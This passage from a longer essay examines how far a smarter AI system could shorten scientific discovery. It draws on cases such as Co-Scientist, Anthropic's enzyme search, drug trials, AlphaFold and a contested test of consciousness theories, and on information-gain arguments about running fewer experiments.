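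Penadés's group lost some of that time to a mistaken assumption. The heads can leave the burst cell without tails and pick up loose ones outside, but for many years, he says, the group took it for granted that whatever came out of an infected cell could already infect others. Co-Scientist did not describe heads picking up tails outside the cell, and it missed several other ideas in the laboratory's paper. But it reached the right overall conclusion and suggested examining the two proteins that control which tails fit.

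Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and it did not. Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025) reports that the results were being withheld because of a pending patent, but that the system received the research question, the introduction and the list of references. People who knew the answer had therefore framed the question and picked out the relevant papers from an enormous literature. "Everything was already published, but in different bits," Penadés says in an interview that Fanatical Futurist (2025) reproduces. Maria Liakata, a language processing researcher at Queen Mary University of London, told Horizons that she was not surprised that AI could combine existing information like this, and she called Google's study "more of a showcase". The case is much like Swanson's fish oil discovery, except that experts had already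 narrowed the search.

Penadés's team also tried other AI systems available at the time. None found the answer, and some missed it even when given the paper that described it. This is more relevant to a successor than the two days are, because it suggests, though from only one question, that systems can differ in what they find in much the same literature. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) asked experts to rank the proposals of four AI systems on 11 research goals. Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best, but random ranking would have given it 2.5.

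Google DeepMind writes that an early hint would have saved Penadés's team years. Suppose a project took five years, three of them lost to a wrong assumption. Having the right hypothesis on the second day would have made the project about 2.5 times faster. Most of the time saved would come from avoiding unnecessary laboratory work, which the speed-up formula doesn't count because it keeps the number of experiments fixed.

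Nobody knows how long confirmation would have taken if Co-Scientist had gone first. Penadés had seen that Costa would need months to test the hypotheses about conjugation, so he chose this question because his laboratory already had the answer. Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues (2025) write in *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* that an AI-generated hypothesis can take decades to validate.

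### Anthropic's enzyme system

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced the first results from a biology group the company had formed that spring. The group had asked Claude to search a large DNA database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for this type of enzyme and selected 20 for a closer look.

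One agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria, beside a gene for a reverse transcriptase and a gene for an unknown protein. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had already identified the enzyme, and that Anthropic considers only the repeats and the extra protein to be new.

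Anthropic estimates that an expert would need weeks or months for the same search. The agents saved this time mainly by working in parallel, since 950 agents running for 21 hours add up to about 20,000 hours, or roughly ten years of one person's full-time work. (An hour of an agent's work may of course achieve more or less than an hour of a scientist's.)

Human scientists did all the laboratory experiments, and they still don't know what the system does. The search took less than 1 percent of the time between the group's formation and the announcement, although some of that time went into building a laboratory. A successor that finished the search in two hours would produce the answer less than a day sooner. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota calls the results interesting but preliminary,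 because they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London says that most of the work is in getting from an "interesting pattern" to "useful knowledge".

There is also a dispute about who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his group has studied these enzymes for four years. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that the group had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He says the group identified them by analysing the same 2022 experimental data that Anthropic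 says its AI tracked down by itself.

Mestre told CNN that either information about his work had somehow reached the model through training or, which he finds more plausible, the search had involved more prior knowledge and human direction than Anthropic's announcement suggests. He does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

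The dispute matters here because each explanation attributes the advantage to a different source. If Mestre's drafts reached the model, Claude had knowledge that other readers lacked, and the case shows little about intelligence. If experts steered the search, they deserve part of the credit. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. If neither is true, two groups independently found the same pattern in existing data, which would be further evidence against premise 3. No public evidence settles which explanation is right. Mestre's four years are a poor measure of how much time Claude saved, since his group was probably not working on this one pattern the whole time.

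### Drug development

A drug often begins as a molecule that attaches to a chosen target in the body. If the molecule is a protein, researchers call it a binder. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* says that engineers used to spend months designing binders for each target. Specialized models have cut this to days or weeks of expert work, and general models such as Claude can cut it further, but laboratory testing still takes weeks.

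At this stage, improving designs helps more than producing them faster. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 40 percent of the designs by Anthropic's Mythos Preview model succeeded against a protein called RBX1, compared with 3.7 percent for human entrants in an earlier competition. If every design succeeded independently at these rates, a batch of ten would contain at least one working binder 99 percent of the time for the model and 31 percent for the human entrants, so the model would rarely need a second round of tests. The success rates are Anthropic's own, and conditions in the earlier competition may have differed.

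Choosing among existing drugs can save laboratory time in the same way. Google DeepMind reports that Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two candidate drugs for liver fibrosis, a form of scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, while neither of Peltz's showed any benefit. With only five drugs, luck could explain much of the difference, and drugs that work in cells may still fail in patients.

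Tests in people take much longer. A phase 1 trial, which mainly tests safety, typically lasts several months. Phase 2 takes from several months to two years, and phase 3, which compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group, takes one to four years. Some of this time goes into recruiting patients and analysing data, which AI could shorten. The rest depends on what the trial measures. If it measures how many patients are alive after five years, it cannot end until five years after the last patient joins.

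Rentosertib, a drug for the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, illustrates the difference between design time and trial time. AI systems helped its maker, Insilico Medicine, choose the target and design the molecule, and the company says it went from target to candidate drug in about 18 months. In a phase 2 trial published in 2025, 71 patients took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out rose by an average of about 98 millilitres at the highest dose and fell by about 20 on placebo. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, so the drug still needs larger and longer trials. A successor that designed the same molecule in a day would have saved most of the 18 months but none of the trial time.

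A successor might save much more time by designing a drug that works. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. If a successor raised this to one in five, the same number of trials would produce twice as many approved drugs, even though each trial took as long as before.

Researchers can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring something that changes sooner. Those testing early HIV drugs had to wait to see which patients fell ill or died. Once scientists had established that the amount of virus in the blood predicts this, later trials could produce results within months. Amodei has this kind of shortcut in mind, and a smarter system might find more of them. But scientists first needed data from slow trials to show that the quick measurement was reliable.

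### What automated laboratories can shorten

Automated laboratories use robots to prepare, run and measure experiments, often with an AI system choosing what to test next. In 2025, researchers at North Carolina State University reported a system that measures chemical reactions continuously as they flow through a tube, instead of waiting for each one to settle. It collected at least ten times as much data as earlier methods in the same time. In early 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to an automated laboratory, had tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making proteins outside living cells and lowered the cost of production by about 40 percent.

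Both systems reduce the time lost to handling, waiting between steps and testing one thing at a time, but neither speeds up the reactions or cells themselves. Google DeepMind, which is investing in such laboratories, writes that they suit only some fields, are expensive to build and cannot speed up natural processes. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots are not close to managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

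Where automation does work, it makes faster thinking more valuable. Suppose half of the 60 laboratory days in the earlier example go on handling and queues, and half on growing cells. If robots do the first half ten times faster, that half takes 3 days instead of 30. The predecessor then finishes in 37 days and the successor in 33.4, which makes the successor 11 percent faster, compared with 6 percent without the robots. But neither can finish in less than 30 days unless it finds a way to grow fewer rounds of cells.

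## Can a smarter system manage with fewer experiments?

A brilliant biologist's cell cultures grow no faster than an ordinary one's, but she may need fewer of them. Premise 4 also includes the claim that greater intelligence gets no more out of each experiment. That claim is weaker than the rest of the premise, and statisticians have a way to measure how much one can learn from an experiment.

### Choosing the most informative test

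Suppose a researcher has 1,000 compounds and knows that exactly one works. Each is equally likely to be the right one, and a test gives a reliable yes or no. Testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. If she can mix 500 compounds in a single test, either answer eliminates half of the 1,000. She can keep halving the remaining compounds this way and find the right one in at most ten tests.

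Information gain measures this difference in bits. The uncertainty among N equally likely candidates is log₂ N bits, so it starts at 9.97 bits here. The researcher has to choose a test before she knows its result, so a test's information gain is the average fall in uncertainty over its possible results, weighted by their probability. Testing 500 compounds together always leaves 500 candidates, which lowers the uncertainty by one bit. Testing a single compound leaves one candidate one time in a thousand, and 999 otherwise.

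| Compounds in the test | Chance of a yes | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.011 bits |
| 100 | 10% | 0.47 bits |
| 250 | 25% | 0.81 bits |
| 500 | 50% | 1 bit |

The researcher calculates this figure for each experiment she could run next and picks the one with the highest. If the experiments differ in price or length, she picks the one with the highest figure per dollar or per day. An experiment whose result she can already predict with certainty has no information gain.

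A yes-or-no test yields at most one bit on average, however clever its designer. A measurement with eight equally likely readings can yield three bits, so four such measurements might be enough for the 1,000 compounds. But if a yes-or-no test gives the wrong answer one time in ten, it yields at most 0.53 bits, and the search needs at least 19 tests on average.

The halving rule, which is based on a measure the statistician Dennis Lindley published in 1956, gives a successor no advantage by itself, because its predecessor can use it too. But a successor can gain by starting with less uncertainty. Suppose both systems have read the same papers, and only the successor notices that they rule out all but 32 of the compounds. The successor then needs five tests, while its predecessor needs ten.

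The advantage is much larger when researchers cannot combine the tests. A doctor, for example, cannot give a patient 500 drugs at once. With one compound per test, the predecessor needs about 500 tests and the successor between 16 and 17, about thirty times fewer. The successor has this advantage only if the right compound is among the 32. And if nothing in the papers distinguishes those 32, it needs new evidence to remove the remaining five bits of uncertainty, however intelligent it is.

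In the earlier example, experiments take up 60 days of a 100-day project, so faster thinking alone could make a system at most 1.67 times as fast as the human scientist. A system that thinks almost instantly and also needs half as many experiments would be about 3.3 times as fast. Once thinking takes almost no time, cutting experiments by a given percentage shortens the whole project by almost the same percentage.

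### Predicting results in neuroscience

A system that narrows 1,000 compounds to 32 has to predict that the other 968 would fail. Several groups have measured how well language models predict experimental results they have not seen.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 2023 abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each of its 200 main questions shows two versions of an abstract, the original and one with the results changed. The version whose text was more predictable to a model counted as its answer. The models averaged 81.4 percent correct, against 63.4 percent for 171 neuroscience experts. Even the experts who rated their knowledge of a question's topic most highly scored 66.2 percent.

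Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones, although models below that size did worse. Further training on neuroscience articles raised the score of one 7-billion-parameter model. So past a certain size, training on more of the relevant literature seems to have helped more than adding parameters.

Luo and colleagues checked for leaked answers by comparing how predictable each abstract was to a model with how well ordinary compression software could shrink it. A memorised text is unusually predictable to the model, but they found no sign of memorisation. The models also did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, although the early papers had more time to appear online as drafts.

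Still, BrainBench is easier than planning an experiment, because one of the two options is always the true result. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on text in reverse order also excelled at BrainBench, and concludes that language models are general pattern learners. A good score may therefore show that a model has learned which results usually go with which methods, but not that it has learned why.

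### Predicting which research idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave a model descriptions of two machine-learning ideas, without the results, and asked it to predict which did better on most of a set of benchmarks. An answer counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the ideas was swapped.

Before further training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 51.9 percent, even with help from a program that searched for related papers. After training on 6,000 older pairs with known winners, it scored 77 percent on 1,585 new pairs. To compare the system with people, Wen and colleagues recruited 25 researchers in language processing and chose 45 pairs from their field. Groups of five experts voted on each pair and got 48.9 percent right, while the trained system got 64.4 percent. The system therefore led the groups by only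 seven pairs. It led the best individual expert on each topic, chosen after the results were known, by two pairs.

The older GPT-3.5 received the same special training as GPT-4.1 but improved only from 45 to 53.7 percent. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knew more recent research. Its knowledge cutoff was June 2024, nearly three years after GPT-3.5's. The performance gap looks much like the advantage a successor might have, but nobody knows how much of it would remain if both models had read the same papers.

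To keep answers from leaking, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair an idea published after GPT-4.1's cutoff and limited the search program to earlier papers. They also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas, and it got 21 right (63.6 percent). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8 percent of the time, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive.

Training on past results may matter more than using a leading model. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) finds that cheaper models trained this way match or beat frontier models at similar comparisons. This weakens the case that general intelligence alone would give a successor an advantage, because its predecessor could catch up by studying more old experiments.

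### Newer models and harder predictions

Results in natural science have proved much harder to predict. In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) collected 405 multiple-choice, free-response and numerical questions about real experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Fifteen models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts working in their own subfields scored about 20 percent. All the experiments came from papers published after March 2025, which Sehwag and colleagues say is later than the models' training cutoffs. They also turned off web search so the models could not look up the papers.

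Scale AI's *SciPredict* leaderboard includes earlier and later models from the same companies:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 17.0% | Gemini 3 Pro: 25.3% |
| OpenAI | o3: 17.9% | GPT-5.2: 20.6% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1: 22.2% | Claude Opus 4.5: 23.1% |

Google's later model answered about 33 more questions correctly than its earlier one. The difference between Anthropic's models was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored higher than the larger o3, so a generally stronger model does not always predict experiments better. These models date from 2025, and newer systems may do better.

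Knowing which predictions to trust matters as much as average accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues asked the experts to rate how predictable each outcome was without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5 percent of the time on the outcomes they rated least predictable and about 80 percent on those they rated most predictable. A laboratory could save money by skipping some of the experiments that experts rate most predictable. The models' ratings were nearly useless for this, because their accuracy stayed around 20 percent whatever rating they gave.

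Luo and colleagues, by contrast, found that models were more often right on BrainBench when they were more confident. The two groups measured confidence differently, which may explain part of the disagreement. Luo and colleagues used the size of the difference between the probabilities a model assigned to two abstracts, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities may contain useful information that its stated confidence does not. A researcher choosing experiments needs good probabilities to calculate information gain correctly.

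Newer models have done better on small machine-learning experiments. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), models proposed changes to programs for eight old data-science competitions. Half of the proposals aimed to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the effect of each change, and the researchers compared 269 predictions from each model with the actual results.

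Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an R² of 0.49, where 1 would mean its predictions rose and fell exactly in line with the results. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra 0.38, while two openly available models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 0.18 and 0.13. In 82 percent of cases, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt. All five models underestimated the size of large changes. The study did not include a human baseline or older versions of the same models.

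In a competition to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed, one change added a column recording whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 predicted a very large improvement and was almost exactly right, while Kimi K3 predicted a decline. A known giver suggests that someone gave a pizza, so a careful reasoner could predict the benefit without running the program. However, Opus 5.5 also predicted that a change in a competition to identify dog breeds would make the results substantially worse, when it actually improved them substantially.

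The results came from new runs, so no model could have read them in advance. But the competitions are public, and the models may have read discussions of what works in them. Each change was also tested only once, so some of the apparent prediction errors may be random variation.

Bansal and colleagues also varied how long each model reasoned. Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at the lowest setting to 0.49 at the highest. The other two leading models also improved, but the two weaker models did not. These improvements are fairly direct evidence against premise 4, because each model and its corpus stayed the same. Under a simple statistical model, the idea that a system ranks first achieves, on average, a share of the best idea's gain equal to the square root of R². For Opus 5.5, longer reasoning would raise that share from about 59 to 70 percent. A laboratory that can test only one idea would therefore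 get more, on average, from its one experiment if the system reasoned better.

A different result from the same month supports the sceptics. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of machine-learning experiments. Giving models lessons from past experiments improved their predictions of new ones. In repeated rounds of research with a fixed number of choices, lessons from the same research setting increased the best improvement found by 15.8 percent, and lessons from other settings by 11.6 percent. Across 13 models, adding these lessons could improve the ranking of ideas more than switching models or reasoning for longer. A predecessor with good laboratory records might therefore choose experiments better than a successor without them.

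### An AI system that uses information gain

A research system also has to use its predictions to choose experiments. *Bayesian Model Discovery with Language Models* (Yuh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this in a loop. It tries to find the equation that governs an unknown process, such as the rate of a chemical reaction, from a few measurements.

The language model looks at the first measurements and proposes about a dozen equations with unknown constants. A separate statistical program estimates the constants and gives each equation a weight according to how well it accounts for the data. It then searches for the experiment with the highest expected information gain about both the equations and their constants:

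Information gain = average of log₂[p(y | x, m, θ) / q(y | x)]

Here x is the experiment, y is a possible result, and p is the probability of y under one equation m with constants θ. Averaging that probability over all the equations and their possible constants gives q. The gain is averaged over the results the program predicts are possible. If every version of every equation predicts the same thing, p equals q and the gain is zero. If two equally likely equations predict different results with certainty, p is 1 and q is one half, so the experiment yields one bit.

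After each result, the program updates the constants and weights. It shows the language model which equations are best supported by the data and where their predictions were wrong, and the language model proposes three more. The program keeps at most twelve equations, but every fifth round the language model can select up to two dropped equations for it to reconsider. In one run, none of the original equations was correct, but the correct one appeared after nine measurements and eventually received the highest weight.

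Yuh and colleagues tested Bayesian Model Discovery on four sets of simulated problems, covering enzyme reactions, ecological and statistical processes, forces and motion, and invented laws of physics. For three of the sets, they removed the variable names and problem descriptions so the language model could not easily recognise a textbook equation. Bayesian Model Discovery ended with lower prediction errors than every other method on all four sets. The other methods included asking the language model to predict results directly, and LLM-AutoSciLab, which picks experiments where its competing hypotheses predict different results. On three of the sets, Bayesian Model Discovery sometimes recovered the exact form of the equation, while LLM-AutoSciLab never did. However, Yuh and colleagues left failed runs of the competing systems out of the averages, so the comparisons do not always cover the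 same problems.

Other tests help explain the improvement. In an earlier set of runs, choosing experiments by information gain instead of at random halved the final error on the enzyme problems with the same number of measurements. On the ecological and statistical problems, it cut the error to less than a fifth. Another test didn't let the methods choose experiments, and gave them all the same 20 measurements and the same 12 equations, one of them correct. The language model's direct predictions had errors 4.7 times as large as those from the equations the statistical program chose and fitted. But the language model picked the correct equation more often than the program on two of the four sets.

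All the methods used Claude Opus 5.5, so these results show the value of a better procedure rather than a smarter model. A predecessor could use the same procedure. The successor's advantage would have to come mainly from proposing better equations, because no experiment can confirm an equation nobody has proposed. Researchers could measure that advantage by running the same loop with an older model, but Yuh and colleagues did not.

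The test worlds are also simpler than a laboratory. Each simulated process follows a fixed equation, and the computer returns a result as soon as the system asks for it. A contaminated sample or a faulty instrument can ruin a real experiment without the scientist knowing. Yuh and colleagues leave tests on real experiments to future work.

### Designs that tolerate unknown values

An inventor may not need to know a quantity that a scientist would want to measure. Nick Bostrom made this point to Timothy Lee, who had objected in an interview for Understanding AI that nanotechnology would take years of trial and error. Bostrom said that one molecular structure might work only if the designer had measured certain values precisely, but a smarter designer would see many other possible structures and could choose one "more robust to uncertainty, that you can be quite confident would work". He compared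 this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them.

Bostrom's designer needs to gain fewer bits of information. Suppose an unknown quantity has 32 equally likely values, and a delicate design works only if the builder knows which one is correct. Finding out takes five yes-or-no tests. A design that works for all 32 values needs none of those tests, because the builder doesn't have to learn the value. Engineers already do something similar when they make a bridge stronger than their calculations require.

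Lee accepts that future AI systems could speed up nanotechnology by suggesting new approaches. But he cites Thomas Edison's saying that genius is 1 percent inspiration and 99 percent perspiration, and argues that the perspiration will require a great deal of human help. He also expects it to require machinery as complex as the equipment that makes advanced computer chips.

Edison's percentages are a saying rather than a measurement, and Lee's reply does not quite answer Bostrom. Part of Edison's perspiration was his search for a filament, which is the kind of work a better design might avoid. Lee's point about machinery and human help is stronger, because a design that works the first time still has to be built. Bostrom's argument also has a gap, because a designer can allow for an unknown value only if it knows the value's rough range, and it cannot allow for an effect it has never considered.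 He gives no example of a complex new technology that worked without testing. His argument makes it plausible that a successor would need fewer prototypes, but not that it would need none.

### When a prediction replaces a measurement

The best-known case of AI predictions replacing many laboratory measurements is protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which affects what the protein does. To measure the shape, biologists often grow the protein into crystals and study how the crystals scatter X-rays, or freeze it and photograph it with an electron microscope. Measuring a single structure can take months or years.

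In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins from their amino-acid sequences in a competition called CASP. To guard against leaked answers, the organisers used proteins whose structures laboratories had measured but not yet published. AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable to a laboratory measurement. DeepMind and its partners later released more than 200 million predicted structures. Biologists can now often start from a predicted structure instead of waiting for a laboratory to measure one.

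AlphaFold 2 could not have learned this without earlier experiments. It trained on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scientists started filling in 1971 and that held about 170,000 structures by 2020. It also used the measured sequences of related proteins from many species. These helped because two distant positions in the chain that tend to change together may touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold 2 therefore reduced the need for new experiments by making better use of decades of earlier ones.

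The first AlphaFold won the 2018 competition's structure-prediction category for the hardest proteins. Both versions trained on structures that laboratories had released by spring 2018, yet the median score on the hardest proteins rose from roughly 60 for the first version to 87 for AlphaFold 2. The two competitions used different proteins, and AlphaFold 2 had a larger collection of sequences to draw on. But it had almost no newer structures to learn from, so much of the improvement probably came from a better design.

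Many questions about proteins still require laboratory experiments. AlphaFold 2 usually predicts one fixed shape, but many proteins move between several, and some stretches of protein have no stable shape to predict. It is also less reliable at predicting the effect of a single mutation. AlphaFold 2 gives each part of a structure a confidence score, which is a fairly good guide to accuracy, so biologists can rely on the high-scoring parts for many purposes and save their laboratory time for the rest.

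## How do competing theories slow discovery?

A scientist can carry out an experiment carefully and still draw the wrong conclusion. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined samples from the stomachs of more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there, but he had used a stain that shows the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* poorly. For the next three decades, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on acid and stress. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found *H. pylori* in most of their ulcer patients, and antibiotics were later found to cure the disease.

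Palmer's result was consistent with a stomach that has either no bacteria or bacteria that the stain did not reveal. This is an example of underdetermination, where the available evidence fits more than one theory. A successor that worked out sooner which theory was right would learn more from the same results, contrary to premise 4.

### Why a failed prediction may not refute a theory

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a physicist never tests a hypothesis in isolation. To get a prediction from it, she also needs auxiliary assumptions, such as that the instrument works and the sample is pure. If the prediction fails, she can conclude only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. The philosopher W. V. Quine went further in 1951, arguing that people can hold on to any statement, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs.

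Some ways of assigning the blame are still more reasonable than others. Suppose two doctors in 1954 both think it 50 percent likely that bacteria live in the stomach. Dr A is 95 percent sure that Palmer's stain would show the bacteria if they were there, and Dr B is only 60 percent sure. Because they differ about the stain, when Palmer finds nothing, by the rules of probability Dr A should lower her estimate to about 5 percent and Dr B should lower his to about 29 percent.

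They could have learned something about the stain from the library. In 1940 two doctors in Boston had used a silver stain and reported bacteria in more than a third of the stomachs they examined. A better reader might have asked whether the stain explained the difference, and staining the same samples both ways would have been a quick test. (This is much easier to see in hindsight.)

Scientists are sometimes right to blame an auxiliary assumption rather than the theory itself. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers blamed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. They also blamed an unknown planet when Mercury strayed from its predicted orbit, but in that case Newton's theory was wrong.

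### How much evidence separates two theories?

A dispute between theories can last because they predict the same results, because an experiment that would distinguish between them is too expensive, or because researchers do not accept the result of such an experiment. A smarter system can shorten some of these delays more than others.

Suppose two theories start with even odds, and researchers want odds of 100 to 1 before they drop one. The true theory predicts that a treatment will succeed in 60 percent of trials, and its rival predicts 50 percent. Each success multiplies the odds in favour of the true theory by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each failure multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. In 230 trials we expect 138 successes and 92 failures, which gives odds of about 103 to 1 (1.2¹³⁸ × 0.8⁹²).

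More generally, if the true theory predicts success with probability p and its rival with probability q, then on average researchers need:

Trials = ln 100 / [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))]

| True theory's prediction | Rival's prediction | Trials needed on average |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | about 3 |
| 70% | 50% | about 56 |
| 60% | 50% | about 230 |
| 51% | 50% | about 23,000 |
| 50% | 50% | no number is enough |

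These are averages, and luck matters a lot when there are few trials. If success has a 90 percent chance under one theory and a 10 percent chance under the other, three successes in a row give odds of 729 to 1 in favor of the first theory, but two successes and a failure give only 9 to 1.

Two theories that almost agree about one experiment may disagree sharply about another. If a successor finds a case where one theory predicts 90 percent and the other 10 percent, it needs about three trials to tell them apart instead of 230. For example, GPT-5 Pro suggested adding mannose to immune cells to try to separate two explanations of the same result. Once somebody has worked out what each theory predicts in untried situations, any system can pick the test with the highest information gain. Extra intelligence could help a great deal with working out those predictions.

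When two theories predict the same result for every possible experiment, more data cannot help physicists choose between them, though more thought sometimes can. In 1926 physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics, one by Werner Heisenberg and one by Erwin Schrödinger, which looked very different. Schrödinger argued that they were mathematically equivalent, so physicists did not need an experiment to choose between them. David Bohm's 1952 version is a harder case because it matches the standard predictions for ordinary experiments but describes a different underlying world. Physicists still disagree about whether to believe it.

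A successor could also propose a better theory. Odds of 100 to 1 show only that one theory is favored over another, and both may be false. In Yuh and colleagues' simulation, when the starting list lacked the right equation, the system used measurements to choose between wrong ones.

### A test agreed in advance

PsyPost's *consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown* mentions a 2022 review that listed 22 theories of consciousness based on the biology of the brain, and a broader 2024 count of more than 200. To make progress, some researchers tried an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand what each result would mean.

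*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports the Cogitate Consortium's results. According to global neuronal workspace theory, a person becomes conscious of something when the brain amplifies the information and broadcasts it widely. In this theory, the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its supporters expect to find this kind of network mainly at the back of the cortex.

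Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published their plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*, before any results appeared, so neither side could adjust its predictions to fit the data. The consortium recruited 256 people. It scanned 120 with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in the brain, and 102 with MEG, which picks up the brain's magnetic fields. The other 34 were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes inside their skulls. Everyone looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Neutral researchers collected and analysed the data.

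| Question | Workspace prediction | Integrated information prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where can researchers read from brain activity what a person sees? | The prefrontal cortex as well as the back | Best at the back, with nothing added by the front | They could read the category in both places, but the direction a face was turned almost only at the back |
| What happens while an image stays in view? | A burst of prefrontal activity when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as the image lasts | Some lasting activity at the back, and no second prefrontal burst as predicted |
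| Which regions synchronise? | A brief link between visual areas and the prefrontal cortex | A lasting link within the back of the cortex | The measure agreed in advance supported neither |

On the second question, 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back of the brain recorded activity that lasted as long as the image. None of the 655 prefrontal electrodes showed the predicted pair of bursts. On the third question, a measure outside the main plan did show brief links of the kind workspace theory predicts.

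Some results did not distinguish between the theories. Researchers could not identify what people saw any more accurately when they added prefrontal activity to activity from the back of the brain. Integrated information theory predicts this, but so does workspace theory, because broadcasting a message adds no information to it.

Ferrante and colleagues conclude that the results seriously challenge both theories, and they decline to name a winner. Supporters of integrated information theory responded much as Duhem would have expected. They pointed out that only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, where they had predicted a lasting link, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. They also suggested that the link might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted. The shortage of electrodes is a fair objection, and Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge it. Supporters of workspace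 theory can less easily blame the method for the missing second burst, because the same method detected such bursts elsewhere in the brain, as well as strong prefrontal responses when the images appeared.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures* (2026) reports that supporters of workspace theory have nevertheless published their own reading of the data, but argues that the measurements are the more important problem. The dispute has also been bitter. In September 2023, after the first results came out, more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

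The test was slow as well as inconclusive. BiopharmaTrend's *No Clear Winner* traces it to a workshop in 2018. Data collection started in 2019, and analysis ran through 2024. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned test of the same two theories in non-human primates and mice.

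A successor could have shortened the planning and analysis, but not the scanning of 256 people. It might have helped more by finding a better prediction. Both theories have a mathematical or computational core that is difficult to test directly, so the experiment tested where and when supporters expect that core to operate in the brain. If those predictions fail, supporters can change these details and keep the core. If a successor derived a testable prediction from the core itself, supporters would find a failure much harder to explain away.

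Ferrante and colleagues also say the field urgently needs a formal way to combine evidence from different measurements and give more weight to a theory's central predictions. Without one, two people can accept every result in the table and still disagree about which theory did better.

### When researchers resist a new idea

The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins because "its opponents eventually die" and a younger generation grows up with it. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. They identified 452 eminent scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. They followed 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked and compared them with 31,142 similar subfields whose eminent scientists were still alive.

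After a scientist died, papers by their former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison subfields, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 percent. After five years, the extra papers had made up for the decline among collaborators.

The newcomers' output of papers that ended up among the most cited 1 percent also rose by about 38 percent, while their output of little-cited papers did not rise. Most of the newcomers came from other fields. They worked on the subfield's main topics but drew on different earlier research, and the growth came from papers that cited nothing already in the subfield.

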